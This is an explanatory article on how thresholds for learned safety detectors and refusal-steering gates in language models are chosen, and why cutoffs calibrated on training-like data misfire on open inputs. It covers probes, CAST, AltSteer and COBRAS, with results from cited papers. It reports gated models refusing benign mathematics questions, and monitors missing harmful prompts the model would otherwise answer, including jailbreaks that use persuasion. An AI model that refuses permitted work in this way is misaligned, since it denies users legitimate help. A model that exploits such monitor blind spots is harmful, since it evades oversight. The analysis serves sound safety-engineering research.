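# Abstain thresholds on learned detectors: why a cutoff validated on training data can fail on open inputs

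## How a threshold on a detector's score decides when to intervene

An abstain threshold is the score below which an automated safeguard does not intervene in a language model's behavior. Companies that run language models (programs that write text one token, or word fragment, at a time) often want to intervene in only a few requests, for example by refusing one about building a weapon, and to answer the rest as usual. A common way to do this is with a gate, which combines a detector and a threshold, or cutoff. The detector, a function learned from labelled examples, gives each request a numerical score. If the score passes the threshold, the gate fires and the intervention goes ahead. Otherwise, the gate abstains and the model behaves as it normally would.

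Developers mostly choose the cutoff using examples much like the ones that trained the detector. They then apply it to open inputs, meaning whatever users send, on any topic and at any length. A cutoff chosen in the first setting may not work in the second, and several research groups tested whether it does between 2024 and 2026.

### One request through a gate

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to break into a company's network. The model splits the request into tokens and runs them through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of a few thousand numbers for every token. These lists, called activations, contain much information about the text, including what kind of request it is. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract that information.

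*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest kind takes each token's activations from one layer near the middle of the model, computes their weighted sum using learned weights, and averages the sums over all the tokens. A standard formula then converts the average to a score between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system runs a mitigation in place of the ordinary reply. Otherwise the model continues writing.

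During training, an optimiser adjusts the weights until the scores on a collection of labelled requests match the labels as closely as possible. Somebody then has to choose the threshold τ after training.

Probes appeal to developers because they take little extra compute. The model already has to compute its activations, so the probe adds only a small calculation. The main alternative is to have a second language model read every exchange. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the compute if the second model is about as capable as the first.

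The mitigation can be a canned refusal, a block, an alarm to a human reviewer, or steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) breaks steering into three steps. The developer first compares activations on examples that show some behaviour, such as refusing, with activations on examples that don't, and extracts the difference as a vector v. While the model runs, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations h at a chosen layer, so that h becomes h + k·v. The model then finishes its answer from the altered activations, with its weights unchanged.

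Steering without a gate applies to every input. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to a small Qwen chat model, it refused to write a story romanticising suicide, as intended, but also refused to name two countries that use the euro. Their remedy, conditional activation steering, uses the simplest form of gate, which multiplies k·v by 1 if a similarity score passes a threshold and by 0 if it does not.

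### Two meanings of "abstain"

"Abstain" has an older sense in statistics that is easy to confuse with this one. There, a model abstains when it withholds a prediction because it would probably be wrong. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to classify an input, and *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys the large literature that followed.

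Chow's rule chooses between answering and declining by comparing their expected penalties. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and a fixed amount c, less than one half, to declining. Let p be the probability of the likeliest class given the input. Answering has an expected penalty of 1 − p, and declining has a penalty of c, so the system should answer when p is above 1 − c and decline otherwise. With two classes, harmful and harmless, and c = 0.2, the system labels an input harmful if the probability of harm exceeds 0.8, labels it harmless if that probability is under 0.2, and declines in between.

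A gate has no such middle region. It abstains both on a request that is almost certainly innocent and on one that scores just below the cutoff. In both cases the user gets the model's normal answer, so abstaining is a decision to treat the request as benign. Chow's idea of abstention is closer to deferring, where an uncertain input goes to a stronger, more expensive judge. Google's cyber probes can also defer, using a second threshold. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes declining because the classes overlap from declining because the training data held little or nothing like the input. A threshold on one score does not cover the second case, which needs a support check, a separate test of whether the input lies near the detector's training data.

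Charoenphakdee and colleagues also state a two-action variant of Chow's rule, which does fit a gate. Let a wrong firing have a loss of a and a missed target a loss of 1 − a, and let p now be the probability that the request is a target. The expected loss is a(1 − p) for firing and (1 − a)p for abstaining, so firing has the lower expected loss exactly when p > a. If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong firing, then a = 0.1 and the gate should fire on any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful.

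A threshold is therefore the right kind of rule for this decision, provided that it applies to a true probability. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, stress that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections only if the class probabilities are exactly known. In their example, two bell curves overlap, and the probability estimates contain significant errors in the overlap. The rule then accepts some inputs it should reject and rejects some it should accept, and no single threshold corrects both mistakes. Charoenphakdee and colleagues add that the estimate doesn't have to be exact, because only the side of the cutoff on which it falls affects the decision, though the cutoff must still be in the right place. At a cutoff of 0.8, for example, estimates of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action.

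A probe's raw score usually fails the requirement, even when it runs from 0 to 1 and looks like a probability. Suppose, generously, that a probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives perfect probabilities for that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means odds of nine to one in favour of harm. If the same probe is used on traffic where one request in 1,000 is harmful, with nothing else different, a score of 0.9 means odds of only nine to 999, or a probability of harm of about 0.9%.

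### Setting the threshold by counting

Developers who can't trust the score as a probability can still count a gate's errors at a given threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs on which the gate fires, and the detection rate (or true-positive rate) is the share of target inputs on which it fires. Raising the threshold never increases either rate.

Each rate depends on the inputs tested as well as on the gate. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports results for HERALD, a detector of harmful prompts, on seven benign benchmarks. Using one Llama model, HERALD wrongly flagged 5.3% of the general instructions in the Alpaca dataset and none of the programming or school-mathematics problems. The average over the seven benchmarks was about 1.2%, which would change with a different mix of inputs.

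A third measure, AUROC, involves no threshold. It is the probability that a random target input scores higher than a random benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Researchers like it because it sums up a detector in one number, but it doesn't show how a gate will behave at the threshold in use. If 95 of 100 benign requests score below every harmful request and the other five score above every harmful request, the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold that lets the gate fire on only one of those 100 benign requests must be higher than every harmful score, so the gate detects no harmful requests.

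The developer usually starts by choosing a false-positive budget, the share of benign inputs on which the gate may fire. The developer then scores a set of benign examples (the calibration set) and puts the threshold at the (1 − budget) quantile of those scores. For a budget of 1%, this is the score that 99% of the calibration examples do not exceed. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds this way for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They then measure the realised false-positive rate, the share of a separate set of benign inputs on which the gate fires. They use a budget of 5%, for comparison with earlier studies, and a stricter one of 1%, which they consider closer to what deployment requires.

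*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a version that comes with a proof. The method sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − budget), rounded up. With 1,000 examples and a 1% budget, that is position 991. If a new benign request comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and only ten of those places lie above the threshold. The chance of a wrong firing is therefore at most 10 in 1,001, or just under 1%, and ties can only lower it. The proof assumes nothing about what the detector measures or how good it is.

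The guarantee holds on average over the possible calibration sets, so the rate for any particular set will differ somewhat. For a budget of 10% and 1,000 examples, Angelopoulos and Bates find that the realised rate typically falls between 8% and 12%. For a 1% budget, their formula gives the rate a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.1 with 10,000. The guarantee is also an average over all benign inputs, so it could in principle hold even if every false alarm fell on one group of users. It does not cover the detection rate, because the calculation uses no harmful examples.

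The proof applies only if the new request comes from the same source as the old ones. The technical condition is exchangeability, which Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues explain as every ordering of the examples being equally probable. If the new request were shuffled in among the old ones, nothing about the scores would help to identify it. When new inputs come from a different source (a distribution shift), the proof no longer applies, and the realised rate can be higher or lower than the budget.

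The share of messages a threshold flags can change even between two collections of real conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold at the score that flags 1% of 10,000 benign opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The pool excludes long messages, duplicates, conversations flagged as toxic, and anything that overlaps with the probes' training data. The paper then applies the same filters to another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, to build a second pool. The WildChat thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of it.

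### What errors cost when targets are rare

Whether a false-positive rate of 1% is small depends on how rare the targets are. If 1,000 out of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a gate that detects 90% of the harmful ones fires correctly 900 times. At a 1% false-positive rate, it also fires on 9,990 of the 999,000 benign requests.

| False-positive rate | Correct firings | Wrong firings | Share of firings that are correct |
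|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | about 47% |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | about 8% |
| 10% | 900 | 99,900 | about 0.9% |

If the gate caught all 1,000 harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate, the share of correct firings would rise only from about 8% to about 9%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rarely the target event occurs.

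The harm from the 9,990 wrong firings depends on which intervention they trigger. If firing only sends the request to a second judge, they use some computing time and may cause a short delay. If firing means refusal, 9,990 people with legitimate questions get turned away, like the person asking about the euro. If firing triggers steering, a benign request may still get an answer, but a worse one, since Lee and colleagues note that strong steering can disrupt the coherence of the text. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* calls over-firing "an invisible cost on legitimate use".

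When the detector wrongly abstains, the model responds as if there were no gate. The harm depends on what the model does next. Many models refuse plainly harmful requests on their own, so missing one of those does little harm. The more harmful misses are requests the model would have answered, and these seem harder to catch. Every monitor in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* flagged refused requests more often than answered ones, and the gap widened after recalibration on the LMSYS pool.

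At a 1% false-positive rate, the gate in the example fires wrongly 9,990 times to stop 900 harmful requests, or about 11 times for each. The gate is better than no gate if one harmful answer does more damage than 11 wrong firings. At a 10% false-positive rate, the ratio rises to 111 wrong firings for each harmful request stopped. If the model would have refused half of those 900 requests anyway, both ratios double.

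## Conditional activation steering: a refusal gate that fires on mathematics questions

Lee and colleagues presented conditional activation steering (CAST), their gated form of refusal steering, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It did well in its original tests, and several later papers on steering use it as a baseline. But Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *AltSteer* that a Llama model solved 74.6% of a standard set of school mathematics problems without a CAST gate but only 0.4% with one.

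### The condition vector and the score

CAST uses a refusal vector v and a condition vector c, which is used to compute the gate's score. Lee and colleagues derived v from 10,000 contrasting pairs. They made the pairs by taking 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and following each with typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me").

To obtain c, Lee and colleagues compared prompts instead of answers. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the model, averaged each prompt's activations over all its tokens at a given layer, and centred the results on their mean. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these averages vary most, called the first component, which becomes c for that layer. They treat it as the most significant distinction between the two kinds of prompt. But the calculation isn't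 specific to harm, so c may also reflect any differences in subject or tone between the harmful and harmless prompts.

When a new request arrives, the software takes its activations h at the chosen layer and projects them onto c, which keeps only the part of h that lies along c. It then computes the cosine similarity between h and this projection. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Since the projection equals (c·h / c·c)c, the score s simplifies to

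s = |c·h| / (|c| |h|),

which is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. (Lee and colleagues also apply a tanh function to the projection, which changes small values very little.) The score therefore measures how much of the activation lies along c's line, regardless of which way along the line it points.

The gate fires if s is above the threshold θ or, for some models, if s is below it. The software checks this only once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate fires, the software adds the refusal vector at every token of the answer, so one wrong decision affects the whole answer.

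### Choosing θ on the contrast data

A grid search sets θ together with the layer and the direction of the comparison. It tries many combinations, restricted to the first half of the model's layers, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the prompts that produced c. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of firings that are correct:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct firings, FP the number of wrong firings and FN the number of missed targets.

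F1 weights a wrong firing and a miss equally, even when one does more harm in practice. It also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts, which is half in the contrast data. A gate that detects 90% of harmful prompts and fires on 2% of harmless ones has an F1 of about 0.94 on such data. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same gate has an F1 of about 0.08, because wrong firings outnumber correct ones by about 22 to one.

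Lee and colleagues describe the method as highly sensitive to its settings, and thresholds do not carry over between models. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model with 8 billion parameters, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, which is about the same size.

For the harm condition, Lee and colleagues had the language model Mixtral write 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories, modelled on the SORRY-Bench benchmark. They paired each of the 4,050 prompts with a randomly chosen Alpaca instruction. The two sets differ in much more than harm. One printed example pairs a request for insults to use on a mother-in-law at Easter dinner with a question about why robots are important in manufacturing. Another pairs a request for a misogynistic insult with a question about which continent Tunisia is in. The harmful examples are mostly about people and hostile in tone,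 sometimes with a personal backstory. The harmless ones are impersonal requests for facts or edits, a few with typing errors, and none is a mathematics problem. The two sets may also differ in length, and the researchers acknowledge that averaging activations over all tokens could introduce length-related biases. A search for the highest F1 will use any of these differences that helps to separate the sets.

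Lee and colleagues matched the prompts more closely in a second group of experiments, where they had GPT-4o rewrite Alpaca instructions to bring in five sensitive subjects while keeping the first word and approximate length. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist". They did not do this for the general harm condition.

### Results on similar prompts

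Lee and colleagues tested the harm gate on 450 SORRY-Bench prompts and 500 Alpaca instructions that they had not used to build it. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model refused without steering, with the refusal vector applied to every input, and with the gate.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: always steered | Harmful: gated | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: always steered | Harmless: gated |
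|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

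The gate kept most of the extra refusals of harmful prompts and removed nearly all the refusals of harmless prompts that ungated steering had caused. However, the gate may have fired more often than the refusal rates suggest. Danube 3 refused only 46% of harmless prompts even when steering applied to all of them, so some wrong firings would not show up as refusals. The refusal rates could also be inflated, because Lee and colleagues counted any reply containing certain words, such as "illegal" or "sorry", as a refusal.

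A more serious limitation is that the test prompts closely resembled the contrast data, so a gate that distinguished SORRY-Bench prompts from Alpaca prompts by tone or subject would have performed just as well.

Even on similar prompts, the results depend heavily on the model. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, ran CAST on six models using Lee and colleagues' five-subject data. With a gate for crime planning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 81.8% of the target prompts and 1.8% of the harmless ones. Llama-3.2-1B refused 65.4% and 48.6%, the same as with ungated steering, which suggests that its gate fired on every prompt. With a gate for sexual content, Llama-3.2-3B refused only 9.8% of the target prompts. Kasliwal and colleagues were proposing a rival method and ran each setting only once, so their exact figures warrant some caution.

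### The test on mathematics

Kwon and colleagues tested whether such gates still work on datasets not used to build them. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used Lee and colleagues' grid search to choose a gate at layer 13 with θ = 0.25. They then scored benign questions from MATH500 (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems), along with harmful prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections for testing refusals. Many of the mathematics questions fell in the region where CAST fires.

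The paper's accuracy results show the damage. The table covers all four benign benchmarks in the paper and includes its own method, AltSteer. For XSTest, which contains 250 safe questions that a model might mistake for dangerous ones, the figure is the percentage the model answers. For AlpacaEval, which tests general instructions, the figure is the percentage of comparisons won, with the unsteered model at 50.

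| Benchmark | Llama-3.1: no steering | Llama-3.1: CAST | Llama-3.1: AltSteer | Qwen2.5: no steering | Qwen2.5: CAST | Qwen2.5: AltSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.8 | 1.4 | 32.2 | 47.2 | 3.0 | 48.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.6 | 0.4 | 74.3 | 82.9 | 1.1 | 83.2 |
| XSTest | 93.6 | 87.6 | 93.6 | 96.8 | 93.2 | 95.2 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.0 | 37.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 51.1 |

Kwon and colleagues plot the gate's scores but don't report how often it fired, though we can estimate this from the accuracy figures. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token, so the model should give its usual answer whenever the gate abstains. Llama-3.1 solved 74.6% of GSM8K without steering and 0.4% with CAST, so the gate must have fired on more than 99% of the problems the model could solve without steering. The same reasoning gives at least 95% for Llama-3.1 on MATH500,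 and at least 98% and 93% for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K and MATH500.

The gate probably did not fire on everything, since Llama-3.1 still answered 87.6% of the XSTest questions, which are safe but sound dangerous. It answered far fewer of the arithmetic questions. This may be because the score c partly reflects how closely a prompt resembles an Alpaca instruction, and a word problem full of quantities does not resemble one much. If so, c mixes harm with other properties, and changing θ cannot separate them.

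A developer who looked only at harmful prompts would have seen no problem, because CAST raised Llama-3.1's refusal rate on JailbreakBench from 93% to 100%. Steering without a hard cutoff can also cause this kind of damage. AdaSteer, which varies steering strength with the input, left Llama-3.1 at 71.8% on GSM8K but reduced Qwen2.5 from 82.9% to 7.4%.

Latent Guard, a detector from *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), failed in the opposite way, by missing harmful prompts. It compares a prompt's activations with two prototypes, one for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones. When Kwon and colleagues built the prototypes from Alpaca and MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 harmful prompts, many harmful prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench fell on the harmless side. In the original tests on a Llama 2 chat model, Latent Guard correctly classified every jailbreak that used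 an adversarial suffix or a prompt template, but only 41.6% of those that used persuasion.

CAST doesn't always damage other abilities. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, used it to gate steering against toxic language in three models. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, one model's score fell from 60.8% to 59.1% and the other two barely changed. But the reported settings all kept MMLU within 3% of its original value, so a developer can find a safer setting by checking abilities outside the contrast data.

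Even then, a steady MMLU score does not mean that a gate lets benign requests through. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested CAST and three other steering methods on benign prompts that shared either the structure or the key terms of harmful ones. Across the methods, they found that MMLU could stay almost the same while refusals of these prompts rose sharply.

### Which side unfamiliar inputs fall on

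Every input lands on one side of θ, including inputs unlike anything in the contrast data. The grid search uses F1 to choose whether the gate fires above or below θ, without accounting for what should happen to unfamiliar requests. For the harm condition, it chose above θ in four of Lee and colleagues' seven models and below θ in the other three.

Hermes 2 Pro and Zephyr both have activations of 4,096 numbers, but the Hermes gate fires when the score is below 0.048 and the Zephyr gate fires when it is above 0.558. A vector pointing in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any fixed c. About 99.8% of such vectors would trigger the Hermes gate, and essentially none would trigger Zephyr's. Real activations are not random, so these figures don't estimate actual firing rates, but an input with almost no component along c still leads Hermes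 to refuse and Zephyr to answer normally.

Lee and colleagues also reverse the comparison direction deliberately, so that the gate fires on exactly the inputs it did not fire on before. This turns a detector of legal questions into the rule "if not about legal advice, refuse", which they suggest for specialised assistants. In their tests, such rules also led to refusals on four subjects missing from the contrast data: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. The gate needed no examples of these subjects because it fired on whatever did not look like the permitted one. The rules worked better when the permitted subject was far in meaning from the others, so a model restricted to hate speech refused other subjects more reliably than one restricted to legal opinions.

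A legal-advice service should refuse a mathematics question. A general assistant should allow unfamiliar requests by default, since most are benign, but this will also let through unfamiliar harmful ones. With a single cutoff, a gate can only allow or refuse a request, though some gates, such as COBRAS, instead measure an input's distance from reference prompts.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, criticise threshold rules like CAST's as heuristic and propose steering without a threshold. Their method multiplies h by a learned matrix Δ and adds a multiple of the result to h. They constrain Δ so that Δh is nearly zero for a sample of benign prompts, and train it so that Δh is close to the refusal vector for a sample of malicious ones. The constraint covers only the directions that the benign sample's activations occupy, so a benign request whose activations extend in other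 directions may still receive some steering. This method therefore also depends on the choice of reference prompts.

### A gate based on the model's own refusals

Kwon and colleagues' alternative scores an input by how closely its activations align with the model's refusal direction. To find this direction, they split harmful prompts into those the model refuses and those it answers, then subtract the second group's mean activations from the first's. Because both groups are harmful, the difference should reflect refusal more than harmful subject matter. At each layer, the software computes the cosine between this direction and the activations at the prompt's last token. The gate fires if the average cosine over all layers is above zero.

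With this gate, accuracy on both mathematics benchmarks stayed within one point of the unsteered models. The gate detected 76.5% of harmful prompts with Llama-3.1 and 80.6% with Qwen2.5, and 95.9% and 98.9% of its firings, respectively, were correct. But about 39% of the test inputs were harmful. The false-positive rates work out to roughly 2% and 0.6%, so if one request in 1,000 were harmful, only about 3.5% and 12% of firings would be correct.

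Zero is a natural cutoff for a cosine, and it gave the best F1 of the five values tested. But with Qwen2.5, raising the threshold to just 0.1 reduced detection from 80.6% to 59.3%, and at 0.2 detection fell to 1%. A distribution shift that lowered the scores by similar amounts would have the same effect. In a small test with Llama-3.1, placing one benign exchange before a harmful prompt reduced the firing rate from 93.0% to 89.5%.

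The gate may also be least likely to fire on the harmful requests where a developer most needs it, those the model would otherwise answer. These requests tend to align less with the refusal direction, because that direction is computed from the difference between refused and answered requests. AltSteer left Llama-3.1's refusal rates on four harmful benchmarks unchanged or slightly lower, while CAST raised all four. However, Kwon and colleagues mainly aimed to make the model offer safe alternatives when it refuses.

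The AltSteer evaluation used eight datasets, four harmful and four benign, and mainly two models. In smaller trials, MATH500 accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.0% with Qwen2.5-14B and from 9.8% to 7.4% with Mistral-7B. Two of the four benign datasets consist of mathematics, and none focuses on code, long documents or languages other than English, all of which users send to a general assistant.

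## COBRAS: a steering gate that measures distance from the steering data

A gate can also check whether an input resembles the data used to build the steering, and apply no steering if it doesn't. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes two such checks for COBRAS, a method that steers a model towards a desired behaviour such as truthfulness. CAST's cosine gate only turns steering on or off, but these gates can also reduce its strength.

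### Truthfulness steering without a gate

The truthfulness data come from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, such as where on Earth the sun never shines, with true and false reference answers. Dalili and colleagues made 5,918 question–answer pairs from it and recorded the model's activation at the last token of each pair. They scaled every activation to the same length, so each became a point on a sphere. While the model writes, COBRAS moves the model's activations across this sphere in small steps, towards the points for true answers and away from those for false ones.

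The table shows results for LLaMA3.1-8B. The first column of figures gives the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that two judge models classed as both truthful and informative. The others give the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. Every steering method was fitted only on TruthfulQA. CAA adds the same vector to every activation, while ODESteer and SphericalSteer adapt their steering to each activation.

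| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 61.6 |
| CAA | 61.0 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| CAA, nearest-neighbour gate | 58.6 | 48.9 | 61.6 |
| ODESteer | 62.5 | 20.4 | 60.4 |
| ODESteer, nearest-neighbour gate | 58.2 | 49.5 | 61.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5 | 1.0 | 45.5 |
| SphericalSteer, nearest-neighbour gate | 61.7 | 47.3 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS | 68.1 | 1.3 | 48.5 |
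| COBRAS, nearest-neighbour gate | 63.6 | 47.7 | 61.6 |
| COBRAS, support gate | 64.8 | 48.6 | 61.6 |

Without a gate, COBRAS had the highest TruthfulQA score in the table but almost eliminated the model's ability to solve math problems. Either gate restored that ability and kept most of the gain on TruthfulQA.

Even without a gate, COBRAS adjusts its steering strength with a score. It multiplies each step by 1/(1 + exp(2κ cos(x, μ))), where x is the activation, μ points from the average false answer to the average true one, and κ controls how sharply the strength changes. An activation that already points towards truth therefore gets less steering. But Dalili and colleagues note that if a prompt is unlike any of the steering data, its activation can point away from μ and receive strong steering. GSM8K accuracy fell to 1.0% with SphericalSteer, which uses a similar score.

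Refusal steering can do the same kind of damage. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering every prompt reduced accuracy from 82.5% to 35.6% on GSM8K and from 68.8% to 36.0% on MMLU. Steering only the prompts classified as unsafe gave 84.7% on GSM8K and 66.2% on MMLU. So a gate without a distance check can preserve accuracy on mathematics if its classifier labels mathematics problems as safe.

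### The nearest-neighbour gate

The simpler of the two gates works with any steering method. It takes the activation x at the prompt's last token and measures the angle ρ(x) between x and its 32nd-nearest neighbour among the false-answer activations. It then multiplies the steering by

g(x) = 1 / (1 + (ρ(x)/ρ_ref)^γ)

and keeps this value for the whole answer. To set the reference distance ρ_ref, the software measures how far each false-answer activation lies from its own 32nd-nearest neighbour in the set, and takes the τ-quantile of these distances. The default τ is 0.98, so 98% of the false-answer activations lie within ρ_ref of their 32nd neighbour.

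The exponent γ is 200, which makes the gate almost a hard cutoff. A prompt exactly at the reference distance gets half the steering. A prompt 1% closer gets about 88%, and a prompt 2% farther away gets less than 2%.

Results therefore depend heavily on τ. The next table shows a test of COBRAS with this gate on two models.

| τ | LLaMA3.1-8B: TruthfulQA | LLaMA3.1-8B: GSM8K | Mistral-7B: TruthfulQA |
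|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 36.2 |
| 0.95 | 54.8 | 48.9 | 37.1 |
| 0.98 | 65.5 | 47.5 | 42.7 |
| 0.995 | 69.2 | 11.6 | 59.5 |

LLaMA's TruthfulQA score was much lower at τ = 0.95 than at 0.98, even though a developer might expect the lower setting to leave the steering almost intact on about 95% of the questions. Dalili and colleagues traced this to a mismatch in the calibration. The reference distances come from activations at the end of a question and its answer, but the gate measures the activation at the end of the prompt, before there is an answer. Prompt activations lie farther out. For LLaMA, the median TruthfulQA prompt was at the 96th percentile of the reference distances, and the median GSM8K prompt was at the 99.2nd.

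At τ = 0.95, more than half of the TruthfulQA prompts therefore lose at least half of their steering. At τ = 0.995, more than half of the mathematics prompts keep at least half of theirs. The useful settings for LLaMA lie in the narrow range between these two values, which a developer could not find from the question–answer activations alone. The calibration examples and the inputs were not exchangeable, even though both came from TruthfulQA.

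The range also differs between models. At τ = 0.98, Mistral scored 42.7% on TruthfulQA, compared with 36.9% without steering and about 65% with ungated COBRAS, so the gate removed most of the benefit of steering. Mistral's GSM8K accuracy stayed near 36% at every setting.

### The support gate

To remove the mismatch, the support gate compares prompts with other prompts. It first computes a score u(x) for the activation at the prompt's last token:

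u(x) = −log[ Σⱼ aⱼ exp(−d(x, fⱼ)²/2b) · Σᵢ cᵢ exp(−d(x, tᵢ)²/2b) ].

Here the fⱼ are the false-answer activations, the tᵢ are the true-answer activations, and d is the angle between two activations. The weights aⱼ and cᵢ come from fitting the steering, and b controls how quickly a sample's influence fades with distance. A high u means x has little support from the steering data. When b is very small, u ranks prompts by the sum of their squared distances to the nearest false answer and the nearest true answer.

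The software computes the same score for a reference set of TruthfulQA prompts, also at their last tokens. It then finds r(x), the share of reference prompts with a lower u than the new prompt, and sets the gate to

g(x) = min(1, (1 − r(x)) / (1 − p)).

The coverage parameter p is the percentile up to which steering keeps its full strength. With p = 0.8, a prompt at the 80th percentile gets full steering, one at the 90th gets half, and one with a higher u than every reference prompt gets none.

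The reference scores and the new score come from the same position in a prompt, so a fraction of about 1 − p of questions like those in TruthfulQA will get weaker steering. When evaluating the gate on TruthfulQA itself, Dalili and colleagues took the reference prompts from one half of the questions and tested on the other half.

However, p does not limit how much steering an unfamiliar prompt receives. The calibration uses only target inputs, so it limits how much steering those inputs lose, whereas a false-positive budget uses benign inputs to limit how often a detector fires wrongly. The developer still has to test the gate on outside tasks. The next table gives LLaMA's results at different values of p, including those on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

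| Setting | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 43.0 | 48.7 | 67.1 |
| p = 0.6 | 62.1 | 49.7 | 66.9 |
| p = 0.7 | 63.6 | 49.5 | 65.6 |
| p = 0.8 | 65.4 | 48.1 | 62.9 |
| p = 0.9 | 66.3 | 43.6 | 60.3 |

Raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 added about four points on TruthfulQA, while GSM8K accuracy fell from 49.7% to 43.6%. With the nearest-neighbour gate, GSM8K accuracy fell much more, from 47.5% to 11.6% between two adjacent settings. The better calibration probably helped, but the support gate also has a gradual slope instead of a near-cutoff, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. With Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K accuracy barely changed at any of these values of p.

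The measure of distance also matters. Dalili and colleagues replaced angles with straight-line distances throughout COBRAS and recalibrated the gate at p = 0.7. The TruthfulQA score fell only from 63.6% to 61.5%, but the GSM8K score fell from 49.5% to 15.1%. Both versions gave full steering to the same share of reference prompts, but the straight-line version applied far more steering to the GSM8K mathematics problems.

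### Which questions look unfamiliar

Dalili and colleagues also measured how well u distinguishes prompts in four outside datasets from TruthfulQA prompts. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage and the average share of the steering strength that remains at p = 0.7.

| Dataset | LLaMA3.1-8B: AUROC | LLaMA3.1-8B: steering kept | Mistral-7B: AUROC | Mistral-7B: steering kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
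| Natural Questions | 83.8 | 49.9 | 94.9 | 15.9 |
| TriviaQA | 89.9 | 30.5 | 91.7 | 25.1 |
| GSM8K | 97.8 | 7.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | under 0.1 |

Natural Questions and TriviaQA are harder to separate from TruthfulQA because all three consist of factual questions and the researchers gave them the same instruction. GSM8K and MMLU prompts had their own formats, each with five solved examples before the question. Their near-perfect separation from TruthfulQA therefore reflects format as well as subject, as the researchers acknowledge.

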